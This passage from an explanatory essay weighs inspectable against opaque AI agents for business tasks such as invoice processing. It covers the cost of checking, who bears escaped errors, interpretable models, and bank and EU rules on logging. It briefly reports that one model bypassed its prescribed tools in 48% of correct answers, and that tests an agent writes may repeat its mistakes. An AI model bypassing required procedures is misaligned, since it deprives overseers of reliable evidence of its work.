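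Software is also easier to check than most office work. Pan and colleagues note that coding agents are a rare case in which a company can verify results quickly by running tests, while mistakes by an AI agent handling insurance work may appear only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. An accounts department that doubled its output in the same way would have less protection against errors. More companies will soon face this problem, as 42% of respondents to a 2026 survey of technology executives by Gartner, a consultancy, plan to deploy AI agents within 12 months.

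### Comparing an inspectable agent with an opaque one

The checking formula introduced earlier can put a price on the trade. Suppose the manufacturer can choose between two invoice agents. The inspectable one gets 5% of invoices wrong, and its errors take an average of 5 minutes to find. The opaque one gets only 2% wrong, but its errors take 20 minutes to find. Repairs take 10 minutes with either agent, and reviewers check for whatever time keeps the total cost lowest. The better choice depends on the cost of an escaped error:

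| Cost of an escaped error (minutes) | Inspectable: cost per invoice (minutes) | Inspectable: escaped errors per 10,000 | Opaque: cost per invoice (minutes) | Opaque: escaped errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.8 | 172 | 6.0 | 200 |
| 600 | 14.4 | 85 | 12.0 | 200 |
| 790 | 15.8 | 64 | 15.8 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 17.9 | 42 | 23.7 | 168 |
| 6,000 | 26.0 | 8 | 56.0 | 33 |

At 600 minutes, the opaque agent is cheaper even though more than twice as many errors escape. Its errors are too rare and too hard to find to make checking worthwhile, so the company saves all the reviewers' time and accepts all 200 errors. Above about 790 minutes, or 13 hours, the inspectable agent is cheaper, and by 6,000 minutes it costs less than half as much.

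Choosing the opaque agent may therefore be sensible, but that depends on an error rate that is hard to verify. At 600 minutes per escaped error, the opaque agent saves time only if it gets fewer than about 2.4% of invoices wrong. If its true error rate is 2%, the company would have to recheck roughly 3,400 invoices to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.4%, which would take about 570 hours at ten minutes each. Routine review of the inspectable agent's work provides a continuous, if incomplete, count of errors, but nobody reviews the opaque agent's work, so the company has to do a separate check each time it wants to measure the error rate.

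Accuracy alone can also be a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2%, about a third more than the other's 29.6%.

### Who pays for an escaped error

The department that chooses the agent may not bear all the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose an undetected error takes up 1,200 minutes of staff time, half in accounts payable and half in other departments. Accounts payable counts only its own 600 minutes, so it chooses the opaque agent and checks nothing. The company then uses 24 minutes of staff time per invoice. With the inspectable agent, the total would have been about 19.5 minutes, even if accounts payable had checked only as much as suited its own interests. The company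 loses about 760 hours a month through this choice, although the department's own figures show a saving.

The distortion is greater when the harm falls on people outside the company. If a company bears only a tenth of the harm, the opaque agent will look better to it until the total harm from an error reaches about 7,900 minutes, or more than 130 hours. In Pan and colleagues' insurance example, a wrong decision can delay approval for a patient, who has no say in which agent the company uses.

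Managers could reduce the problem by charging the full cost of each error to the department that chose the agent. This would work only for errors that somebody discovers, so the company would still need to recheck a sample of the agent's work.

### Whether companies have to choose

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that a more capable system is harder to inspect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case against that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that when data consist of well-defined facts, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, a simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one.

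One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending discussed earlier. A short list of rules using only age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. She expected such results more generally because, if many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. She objected to explaining complex models afterwards because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

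Rudin's argument applies only partly to language models. Nobody has a short list of rules for working out which delivery an unfamiliar supplier's email refers to, so her argument does not cover decisions that depend on interpretation. But much of an invoice agent's work comes after the reading, and her argument does cover the fixed comparisons made there. A company can use a language model to extract the quantities, prices and dates, which a reviewer can check against the PDF, and leave the comparisons to ordinary code, as in Ahn and Kim's design.

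Others argue almost the opposite, that more capable models can make inspection easier. A better model might cite the exact line of the receipt, write tests for its own work or review another model's decisions. By the formula, if the opaque agent kept its 2% error rate but its errors took only 5 minutes to find, the total time per invoice would fall from 12 to 9.5 minutes and escaped errors from 200 to 85 per 10,000. The company could spend about 420 hours a month on better records and review screens and still break even.

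Some evidence supports this. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking at He and colleagues' company without an obvious rise in problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can sometimes recognise when it needs help.

But a model's ability doesn't guarantee reliable evidence. The most capable model in Schabert and Peters' experiment bypassed the prescribed tools in 48% of its correct answers about business customers, until the server made it work step by step. Lyu and colleagues found that tests can become the standard for judging an agent simply because they exist, whether or not they measure the right thing. If a model misunderstands a payment policy, the tests it writes may repeat the mistake.

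Some of the developers interviewed favour "regenerative software", in which a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to rebuild a program, and worries less about understanding every line. This replaces inspecting the code with inspecting the tests, which is an improvement only if somebody checks the tests carefully.

The choice between capability and inspection is therefore less stark than it appears from the example of the two invoice agents. Companies can often use a capable model and still require it to leave evidence that a person or a simple program can check against an outside document. Giving up inspection is hardest to avoid where no such document exists, or where the evidence is inside a vendor's model.

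### What the rules leave to the company

Regulators mostly leave it to companies to decide how much inspection to give up. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, recommends testing a model before use, monitoring it afterwards and having independent experts challenge it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves which controls those systems need.

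As a result, the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that predicts loan defaults but not an agent that reads loan files and recommends decisions, although the agent is probably harder to inspect. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

The guidance does address vendors' models, and a bank could choose to apply the same principles to AI. It says that even when a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the bank should understand the model's design and performance and monitor whether it remains accurate. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. That request would be a first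 step towards guidance and wouldn't itself impose duties.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Besides the automatic logging mentioned earlier, it requires companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. For most high-risk systems, the Act sets out what the logs should make possible, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A log could therefore fit the Act's general description and still omit the approval time an auditor needs.

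A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The six-month minimum may be too short for a year-end audit, which can look back ten months or more.

An agent that pays suppliers is unlikely to be high-risk, so its owner will still have to decide what to record after the new dates. Accounting and data-protection laws still apply, but they don't specify which prompts, tool results or model versions to keep. A manufacturer that wants those records from a vendor has to ask for them in the contract, preferably before it moves 10,000 invoices a month to the vendor's agent.
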